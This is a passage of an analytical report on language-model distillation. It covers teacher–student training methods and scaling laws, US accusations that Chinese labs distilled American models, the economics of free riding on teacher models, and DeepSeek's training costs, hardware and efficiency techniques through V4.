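Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all words. Suppose a sentence begins "The cat slept on the" and only three words can follow. Each training step raises or lowers the student's score for a word in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. The last two columns compare the changes produced by the teacher's probabilities with those produced by an ordinary text that happens to continue with "mat".

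| Word | Teacher | Student | Push from the teacher's probabilities | Push from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 70% | 50% | +20 | +50 |
| sofa | 25% | 20% | +5 | −20 |
| moon | 5% | 30% | −25 | −30 |

The loss is 0.95, and it would fall to 0.75 if the student matched the teacher's probabilities exactly. Training on the ordinary text makes the student less likely to write "sofa", although cats do sleep on sofas. A student trained on text alone would need many similar sentences to learn what it could learn from the teacher's probabilities for this one.

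Companies that sell access to their models usually provide only the written answers. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that developers therefore can't train a student model to match the teacher's probabilities. Instead, they train the student to predict the teacher's answers token by token, which most people now also call distillation. Matching probabilities, the original form of distillation, is still possible when the developer owns the teacher or can download it.

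### Why a worked solution teaches more than a score

In RL, a right-or-wrong score gives the student model at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. A teacher's 10,000-token worked solution gives it 10,000 tokens to learn to predict. Most are easy to guess from the preceding text, but some select a method or identify a mistake.

A worked solution also helps with problems on which all the student's own attempts fail, where RL would teach it nothing.

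However, a student that learns only from good solutions gets no practice in recovering from its own errors. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a method that combines the two approaches by having the teacher grade every token of the student's own attempt. McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that, in the company's test, a mathematics model reached 70% on the AIME competition after 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 for RL. But somebody had already paid to train the teacher. The method also needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, which most sellers of closed models don't provide.

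### What passes to the student

Early attempts to imitate frontier models cheaply copied the teacher's style better than its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best student models' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem-solving, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and the raters often missed the errors.

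Narrow imitation worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a student on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one type of factual question, its accuracy on such questions quickly approached ChatGPT's. Using a bigger base model improved the students far more than adding imitation data did. The researchers concluded that open developers should work on better base models instead of relying on imitation.

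That conclusion now looks too pessimistic, at least for reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek released small models made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. The Qwen students learned from about 800,000 examples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). The table gives scores that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collected for R1 and four of its students. MATH is another mathematics test, and GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

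| Model | Parameters active per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95% of its teacher's score on MATH but only about 70% on the two harder tests. A developer that tested only on MATH would wrongly conclude that this student had kept nearly all of the teacher's ability. The smallest student scored little higher on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing.

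Several things had changed since 2023. R1's answers included the reasoning behind them, the base models were much stronger, and the datasets had grown. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* puts a well-known 2023 imitation dataset at about 10 million tokens and one from 2025 at about 10 billion.

Small models also seem to learn more from a teacher than from RL alone. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's distilled model averaged 71.55 across several tests, against 58.45 for a counterpart trained only with RL. Mistral, a French developer, ran a similar comparison with a 24-billion-parameter model and found a much smaller gap, 60.71 against 58.91. The benefit of a teacher therefore varies widely, perhaps because some developers are better at RL than others.

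Epoch AI tried to estimate from such results how much compute distillation saves. Models distilled from R1 appeared to need several times less pretraining compute than other models with the same score on GPQA, and orders of magnitude less on MATH. Savings across a broad range of abilities are probably smaller. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with one sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods behind that result. Epoch AI offers what it calls a weak guess that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by several times but doesn't close it.

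### Scaling laws for distillation

The most careful experiments on the original form of distillation come from Apple. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that three numbers were enough to predict the student's pretraining loss:

student's loss = f(N, D, L)

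N is the student's size, D is the number of tokens it learns from, and L is the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through L, so a small teacher trained for a long time can be as useful as a large one with the same loss.

A better teacher usually produces a better student up to a point, after which the student gets worse because the teacher's predictions are too complex for it to match. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that the gap depends on how much each model can learn, which is only partly determined by its size. A company with little capital and a small base model may therefore gain little from access to the best teacher.

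Distillation also saves compute only up to a point. With enough text and compute, ordinary pretraining gives the student a loss at least as low, though that threshold is higher for larger students. A developer that has no teacher and needs only one student should train the student directly.

Suppose a teacher costs $100 million, distilling a small model (a student) from it costs $5 million, and training an equally good small model without it costs $30 million. One student would cost $105 million with the teacher and $30 million without. With four students the two methods cost the same, and with ten, distillation costs half as much, $150 million instead of $300 million. Large developers spread the teacher's cost across their own small models. Someone who uses another company's teacher doesn't pay to train it, so they save $25 million even on the first student.

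These laws describe pretraining with the teacher's full probabilities, and nobody has shown that they hold when a model learns reasoning from written answers. But Lambert reports a similar pattern for that kind of training in *How distillation is used today*. He writes that open projects have struggled to benefit from the strongest teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better.

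### When a student can pass its teacher

A student can do better than its teacher if it has more capacity. In some of the Apple experiments, large students reached a lower loss than the small teachers that had trained them. Filtering the teacher's answers also helps. If a teacher solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and a program can check the answers, a developer can train the student only on the correct ones. The developer can also collect answers from several teachers, each strong in a different field.

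Leading developers distill from their own models. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, which Interconnects attributes largely to good distillation from internal versions of Opus. Frontier laboratories also keep some models private and use them to produce training data.

RL is the most promising way for a follower to surpass the teacher. The teacher's worked solutions bring the student to the point where some of its attempts succeed, and the student then learns from its own attempts. A teacher can't supply these attempts, because RL adjusts the probability of what the student itself wrote. The developer has to generate them on its own chips, which accounts for most of the compute in RL. Distillation therefore makes it cheap to reach the point where RL can work, but does much less to lower the cost of surpassing the teacher.

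After comparing its distilled models with the ones trained by RL, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) similarly concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that advances beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger RL runs.

### The allegations against Chinese companies

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the training of competing models on their models' output. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaking its rules in more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba about activity in the six weeks to 5 June, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

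| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, and grading answers for RL |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, use of computers |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | agents, software engineering, long tasks |

Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts, and the company competes with all four. It says it traced the February campaigns to the three developers with high confidence. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

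On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly Chinese groups of copying American models on an "industrial scale". In it he promised to share intelligence with American developers and called distillation a fragile foundation for an AI industry, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. In July he said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its new Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

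Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September 2026. They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of acquiring the distilled data. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation campaigns, but they do not accuse it of directing them.

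The agencies advise American companies to watch for suspicious use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers without being told. Some lawyers want stronger measures. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes first restricting exports to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, then sanctioning the people responsible, and blocking all dealings with the companies if they keep distilling.

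The government does not object to distillation itself. In July, Kratsios called its legitimate use vital to open AI development, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

### How much of the gain distillation explains

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation against Moonshot in July and argued that developers in both countries commonly distil models, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In September the ministry called the advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on it, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

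Chinese researchers have published accounts of using American models to train their own, so a flat denial is hard to defend. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. In a 2024 paper, a university team turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. The more serious dispute is over how much such data contributed to the resulting models.

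A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. The advisory's evidence for the importance of distillation is the size and sophistication of the campaigns, but a large number of requests doesn't show how much distillation improved the models.

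Parts of the advisory are also hard to accept as written. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out in the second half of 2025, among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 could have contributed only to later updates, if they were used at all.

Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. This much data could have improved their models noticeably, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for the same stage of training. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, which may slightly understate their importance. At the same length, they would come to 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI thinks about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. However, some of DeepSeek's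 requests only asked Claude to grade answers. Anthropic could also count only the use of its own models that it had detected.

Lambert also doubts the accusation about Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, which he thinks was too soon after Fable 5's release for Fable 5 to have mattered as a teacher. The agencies nevertheless wrote in September that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data.

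The timing of Chinese progress doesn't show whether distilled models depend on frontier teachers. SCSP, an American think tank, measures the gap between the best American and Chinese models with Epoch AI's capability index. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then grew to 9 by November 2025. It widened in a year when, according to the agencies, more Chinese companies took up distillation. A later comparison puts Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158, a difference of less than four months at the frontier's usual rate of progress. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers made real advances and that such scores cannot separate those advances from the effects of distillation.

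### If access closed or the frontier stopped

If leading developers stopped selling access to their best models, followers would lose the cheapest way to start training in fields where only the leaders are strong. Lambert's example is a benchmark of research-level physics on which American models are far ahead. A follower could start training its own model on worked solutions bought from a frontier model. Without them, it would have to pay experts for solutions or start RL with a model that solves very few of the problems.

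Paying experts to write the solutions would cost far more than generating them with a model. At the invented price of $200 a problem used earlier for writing and checking RL tasks, 800,000 worked solutions would cost $160 million. If a model's output cost $10 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens of its answers would cost $40,000. A real project would need fewer human solutions and would discard many of the model's, but the difference in price still explains why developers prefer the model.

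Beren Millidge (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, nevertheless expects that Chinese progress would continue without American teachers. Millidge works at Zyphra, a developer that also trains on other models' output, and makes this argument:

1. American developers pay human experts billions of dollars to write solutions, and China has plenty of experts who could do the same.
2. Developers use a teacher's answers mainly to prepare a model for RL.
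3. The largest gains come from RL, in which the model learns from its own attempts.

Losing the teacher would therefore make the preparation more expensive and leave the main source of progress intact.

DeepSeek's experiments support the claim that a teacher isn't necessary. R1-Zero learned to reason by RL directly from a base model, without any worked solutions, although its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. The base model might already have been trained on reasoning models' output from the web, so DeepSeek repeated the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model released in August 2024, a month before the first reasoning model, o1. Advanced reasoning emerged again. The base models may still have learned from other AI-written text.

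The setback can be roughly estimated. Suppose distillation saves a follower a factor of three in compute, which is one reading of Epoch AI's "several-fold". If the compute needed to match a given capability falls sixfold a year, losing that saving would cost

ln 3 / ln 6 ≈ 0.61 years

or about seven months. The follower's lag would grow once by that amount and then stay constant. For a developer that now trails by six or seven months, that would double the gap. The estimate is too low if distillation is itself one of the reasons that matching becomes cheaper so quickly.

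Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts a temporary setback, which would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies that have their own data. All of them could still learn from open Chinese models, but those models also trail the frontier, and one of the companies would have to pay for the next improvement.

Followers would face a different problem if access stayed open but the leaders ran out of money and stopped improving their models. A follower six months behind could catch up in about six months at its old pace. After that, it would have no better teacher to learn from and would have to pay for its own experiments, so a lack of capital would hold it back too.

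| Source of a follower's gains | Leaders close access | Leaders stop advancing |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting known abilities into smaller models | Continues with open or in-house teachers | Continues, with smaller and smaller gains |
| Learning skills that only the leaders' models have | Slows, because experts or RL must replace the teacher | Stops once the follower has caught up |
| RL on the follower's own attempts | Continues | Continues |
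| Methods that the leaders discovered | Continues as far as the methods become known | Stops once the follower has adopted them |

Only RL continues in full in both cases, and it takes the most compute of any item in the table. The university team that trained Qwen on o1's answers warned early that developers who rely too much on distillation may become dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

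### Who pays for the teacher

The company that builds a teacher pays for the base model, the RL and all the failed experiments, while a rival that distils it pays for the teacher's answers and its own training. Economists call this free riding. The rival has lower costs to recover, so it can charge less, which reduces what the builder can earn.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop, earns $150 million a month while it has no close competitor, and becomes obsolete after eight months. Its developer earns $1.2 billion and makes a $200 million profit. If a distilled rival appears after four months and cuts the developer's income to $50 million a month, the developer earns only $800 million and loses $200 million, although the model is just as good. Investors who expect this will lend less for the next model or ask for a higher return.

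Just Security describes the effect as a subsidy from American developers to the world's AI market. Distillation can substitute for capital for a single follower, but the industry as a whole still relies on the capital that other developers spent on the teacher models, and distillation may discourage those developers from investing again.

It is uncertain how strong the effect is. The builder receives payment for the answers, though usually a tiny fraction of what the teacher cost. Followers also contribute by publishing methods and releasing models. For example, Thinking Machines used output from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the fine-tuning of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. Leading developers have also relied on work they did not pay for. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that they face lawsuits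 from artists, authors and media organisations over their training data.

The builder can protect itself by delaying the release of its best model or selling it only to selected customers. Either would delay close rivals, but the builder would lose sales that help pay for the model. Lambert thinks general access is too important commercially for any leading laboratory to withdraw it soon. A developer short of capital is even less able to withdraw it, because it needs the income from general access to pay for its chips.

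## DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company that came close to the frontier on a small budget. It is based in Hangzhou, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses some of the same chips. American export controls limited which chips DeepSeek could buy, and it took no outside investment until 2026. How much capital it replaced with efficiency depends on what its models actually cost and how good they were.

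### The $5.6 million figure

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the model's training cost by multiplying the hours DeepSeek's chips ran by an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip. The chips were Nvidia H800s, which have the same computing power as H100s but slower connections to other chips.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
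| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training, including RL | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Each trillion took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips, so pretraining lasted about 54 days.

The number of chip-hours is believable. V3 activates 37 billion parameters per token, so at about 6 FLOP for each of them, pretraining took

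6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard scaling formulas to V3 and gets 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, about 10% less than DeepSeek reported. It concludes that V3 did not depart from the known scaling laws. The same calculation puts the cost of the run at only $2.9 million because it assumes a lower chip rent. The dollar figure depends heavily on that assumption.

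DeepSeek wrote that its total leaves out earlier research and experiments, which probably cost much more than the final run. At OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, final training runs took 10–23% of R&D compute spending. If V3's final run took a similar share of the compute used to develop the model, all of that compute, including failed runs, would have cost about $25–58 million. The final run seems to have wasted little compute, since DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

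The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of owning chips. Rent of $2 an hour per chip covers two months' use of a cluster that somebody else has financed. A company that had to buy 2,048 chips, at $32,000 per chip including servers, would need about $65 million before it could start.

The figure also excludes the data that the American agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling from other companies' models. Buying that data would have added little to the total, but the figure also leaves out the larger sum those companies had spent building the models. V3's later training also drew on answers from an early model in DeepSeek's own R1 series, and the 5,000 chip-hours in the table are far too few to include that model's training.

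### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek later published the computing time used for R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, reinforcement learning for R1-Zero ran on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, and training R1 used the same chips for about 80 hours. Preparing worked examples took another 5,000 chip-hours.

| Step | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
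| Worked examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this cost comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. The total is still well below the tens of millions of dollars that rival models reportedly cost, but it leaves out the same costs as before. DeepSeek first tried its method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, and scaled up only after that worked.

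### The chips behind the runs

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had ordered many H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. It puts total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* gives SemiAnalysis' total as about 50,000 chips, which makes the server spending about $32,000 per chip, the price used above. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading.

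The $1.6 billion is nearly 300 times the $5.6 million because it is the price of a fleet that lasts for years, while the $5.6 million is the rent on a small part of that fleet for two months. The 20,000 H800s and H100s alone could supply 175 million chip-hours a year, and V3's training used 1.6% of that.

The size of DeepSeek's fleet matters more to the question of scarce capital than the cost of the run. If SemiAnalysis is roughly right, DeepSeek needed a large stock of hardware to find the methods that made one run so cheap. But SemiAnalysis's figures are outside estimates, and Liang later gave investors a much lower number.

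### Where V3's savings came from

V3's design saves most of its compute through sparse experts. The model has 671 billion parameters but activates only 5.5% of them for each token, so it does about one-eighteenth of the calculation a dense model of the same size would need. The real saving is smaller, because a dense model could be equally good with fewer parameters. Estimates of the saving from mixture-of-experts designs in general range from 2-fold to 20-fold.

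Sparse designs can lose their saving if the model sends too many tokens to a few experts, because the chips that hold those experts work while the others sit idle. Developers usually penalise uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave every expert a priority score, and after each training step it lowered the scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones.

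V3 also compresses its attention memory, the KV cache. A model normally stores two sets of numbers for every earlier token, for each of many parallel attention heads in every layer. For each token, V3 stores one short list of numbers per layer, from which it can rebuild the full sets, plus a small record of the token's position. This makes V3 cheaper to run but explains little of its low training cost. DeepSeek has kept shrinking this memory. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the company's September 2026 model needs 890 bytes per token for the main part of the cache, 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model. For a million tokens, this is a reduction from 389 gigabytes to less than one.

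Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers can in theory double calculation speed. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values, so one unusually large number can force the software to round all the others too coarsely. To limit this, DeepSeek divided the numbers into small groups and scaled each group separately. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision, so the actual gain was less than twofold. In test runs on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training.

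The remaining saving came from overlapping calculation with communication. Experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between machines, and in V3 this took about as long as the calculation. If the chips did one after the other, they would be idle about half the time, so overlapping the two completely would make training up to twice as fast. DeepSeek split the work into chunks so that the chips could process one chunk while another was in transit. It also sent each token to no more than four machines, because the links between machines were about a third as fast as those inside them.

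These gains don't simply multiply. Dividing V3's pretraining compute by its chip-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, which is 17% of the peak for 8-bit arithmetic and about 35% of the peak for 16-bit. Meta reached 38–43% of the 16-bit peak when it trained Llama 3.1-405B, a dense model, on H100s, so DeepSeek got slightly less calculation out of each chip-hour. The 8-bit arithmetic and the overlapping mainly offset the extra communication that sparse experts require and the H800's slower links.

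V3 was cheap to train mostly because it needed less computation. Llama 3.1-405B uses all its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. In 54 days of training Llama, Meta used up to 21 million chip-hours, more than seven times V3's total.

### What changed in V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 and V4.1-Flash on 10 September, according to its release list (DeepSeek, 2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. The formula used for V3 also gives a rough estimate of each model's pretraining compute. For V4.1-Flash, the estimate in the table is based on the assumption that every training token uses all 16 billion parameters that the model activates when generating text.

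| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Estimated pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 |

If DeepSeek got as much calculation out of each chip-hour as it had with V3, pretraining V4-Pro took about 8 million chip-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. The true figure could be much higher, partly because V4's training was less smooth. The loss jumped repeatedly, even after DeepSeek went back to an earlier copy of the model. The company solved the problem with two techniques it says it does not fully understand.

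The largest change in V4 is in how it handles long contexts, which agents need. Most of its layers alternate between two kinds of compressed memory. The first merges every 4 tokens into one entry, and the model reads only the most relevant entries. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro reads 1,024 of 250,000 entries. The second merges every 128 tokens into one entry, and the model reads all the entries, about 7,800 at the same context length. The model also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. At a million tokens, V4-Pro does 27% as much calculation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and needs 10% as much memory, although it activates more parameters. V4-Flash does 10% as much calculation as V3.2 and needs 7% as much memory.

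DeepSeek also changed its later training by using RL to train separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then distilling them into one model. Because DeepSeek owned the specialists, the final model could learn from their full output probabilities.

Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Fortune that Chinese developers found more efficient forms of attention because they had less compute (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). DeepSeek's work on memory and long contexts fits this explanation, but DeepSeek might have found more methods, or better ones, if it had had more chips for experiments.

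### Three cents a test

DeepSeek officially released V4-Flash on 31 July 2026. A few days later, Artificial Analysis found it by far the cheapest well-known model to run, as reported in AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026). Artificial Analysis counted both the price of tokens and the number each model used.

| Model | Score on the firm's index | Average cost per test |
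|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 50 | $0.03 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 or more | $1.86 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59 or more | $3.15 |

V4-Flash was about 105 times cheaper than Fable 5 but clearly weaker, so the price gap doesn't mean that DeepSeek could offer Fable's capability for a hundredth of the price. A fairer comparison would be with Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which, like V4-Flash, scored 50.

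The costs in the table are also customer prices, which include profit. If Anthropic's gross margin were still 40%, as it was in 2025, a test that cost a customer $3.15 would cost Anthropic $1.89, which is 63 times V4-Flash's price. DeepSeek doesn't seem to sell at a loss. In leaked remarks that neither he nor the company has confirmed, Liang said that DeepSeek sets prices so that new hardware pays for itself in ten months. He also said that Nvidia chips last about five years, so the price would be roughly six times the hardware cost, before electricity and other expenses.

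Much of the difference may come from model size. In the same remarks, Liang said the largest models activate about 800 billion parameters per token, some 60 times as many as V4-Flash. If Fable 5 is close to that size, V4-Flash is cheap mainly because it is a much smaller model. DeepSeek's skill is in getting so much capability out of a model as small as V4-Flash.

### Liang's leaked remarks

The remarks come from a transcript that spread on Chinese social media in July 2026. According to Feng's *Low profile, high AI ambition* (2026), it records a meeting of nearly four hours with potential investors. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published a long version, *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026). Huxiu dates the meeting to 20 May and warns that software transcribed the recording, an AI system then edited the text, and the result doesn't separate the speakers. Names and numbers may therefore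 be wrong.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the transcript is broadly genuine. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Liang was annoyed that his private comments had become public and told investors to wait for a second funding round. But Liang was asking for money, so he had a reason to blame DeepSeek's problems on a lack of it.

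凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations, quotes Liang as saying that DeepSeek owned computing power equal to about 20,000 H-class chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. This is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis' estimate. An H20 counts for only a fraction of an H100, which could explain the difference in totals but not the dates. If most of the 20,000 were new, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 before the spring of 2026, about half the number of H800s and H100s that SemiAnalysis had already counted. High-Flyer may have used many of the chips SemiAnalysis counted, or one of the figures may be wrong.

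Liang gave several figures for how far China trails the United States: 6 to 12 months, 12 to 18 months and, in one summary, two years with a twentieth of the compute. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gives the range as 6 to 18 months. All are longer than the gap DeepSeek published in April, when it put V4-Pro about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier, but it based that estimate on reasoning tests run at the model's maximum effort.

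Liang blamed the lag on compute. He acknowledged that DeepSeek's researchers were on the whole behind their American counterparts, but attributed this to a shortage of chips as well, because they had fewer chances to run experiments. This version of his remarks comes from *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), an article by the business news site Jiemian (界面新闻). If he is right, a shortage of capital does more damage over time than the simple models suggest, because in those models less compute lowers the value of researchers' work but not their skill.

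The shortage also affected data. Liang said that DeepSeek could not afford high-quality training data on the American scale, and that half of its core researchers were labelling data. The company was using labour in place of money, which left those researchers less time for research.

But Liang also said that research on chain-of-thought reasoning, the method behind R1, needed mostly ideas and very few chips. R1's published costs support this. Its largest RL run used 512 chips for about eight days, which many companies could have afforded. As Amodei argued, however, RL was then so new that small budgets still produced large gains. By 2026, DeepSeek was scaling up its RL considerably. It used no new algorithms in the later training of V4.1-Flash and improved the model with more data, more tasks and more attempts.

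### Buying more chips

DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round in June 2026. According to Jiemian, it raised over 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion, at a valuation of more than $50 billion. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, Tencent about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and a related investment firm about 5 billion. The round was smaller than Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

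Liang told investors that it would be ideal to spend the money within half a year, because Nvidia chips were worth more to the company than cash. He said that DeepSeek believed in scaling and was nowhere near its limit. He also said that a company short of chips works so hard on efficiency because more efficient calculations let it train a larger model. In August, when it released the official version of V4-Pro, DeepSeek was still expanding its staff, computing capacity and fundraising to regain ground on Chinese rivals, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026).

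In November, *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quoted Liang as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." The leaked transcript contains a sentence with the same meaning, so the quote is probably not separate evidence. In the transcript, Liang says that such a model would need 50,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or 200,000 Huawei 950 chips for training alone. That many GB300s would be two and a half times the number of chips in DeepSeek's whole fleet, and each GB300 is much more powerful than an H100.

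He spoke before the funding round closed, so DeepSeek may now be able to pay for more of this, but it may not be able to get the chips. Export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, and Liang said that Huawei could not make enough of its own. The research firm Rhodium Group still expects money to limit Chinese AI more than chips in the long run. By its estimate, China is building AI infrastructure at 15–20% of the American level, and the revenue of Chinese AI labs is less than 8% of what 13 large listed companies are spending on that infrastructure this year.

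### How far efficiency took DeepSeek

DeepSeek has been most successful at matching old capabilities with fewer resources. V4-Flash's base model activates about a third as many parameters as the base model of V3.2, which is as large as V3, but beats it on most tests. The table gives some of DeepSeek's own results.

| Test of base models | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
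| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| LongBench-V2 (long documents) | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 |
| MATH | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

DeepSeek saved much less on training than on running the model. V4-Flash took only about a quarter less pretraining compute than V3, which came out 16 months earlier. If the compute needed to match a given capability falls sixfold a year, it should have fallen 11-fold in that time. DeepSeek chose to train a small model on more than twice as much text. This takes more compute in training but less for each answer, which makes sense for a company with few chips and many users.

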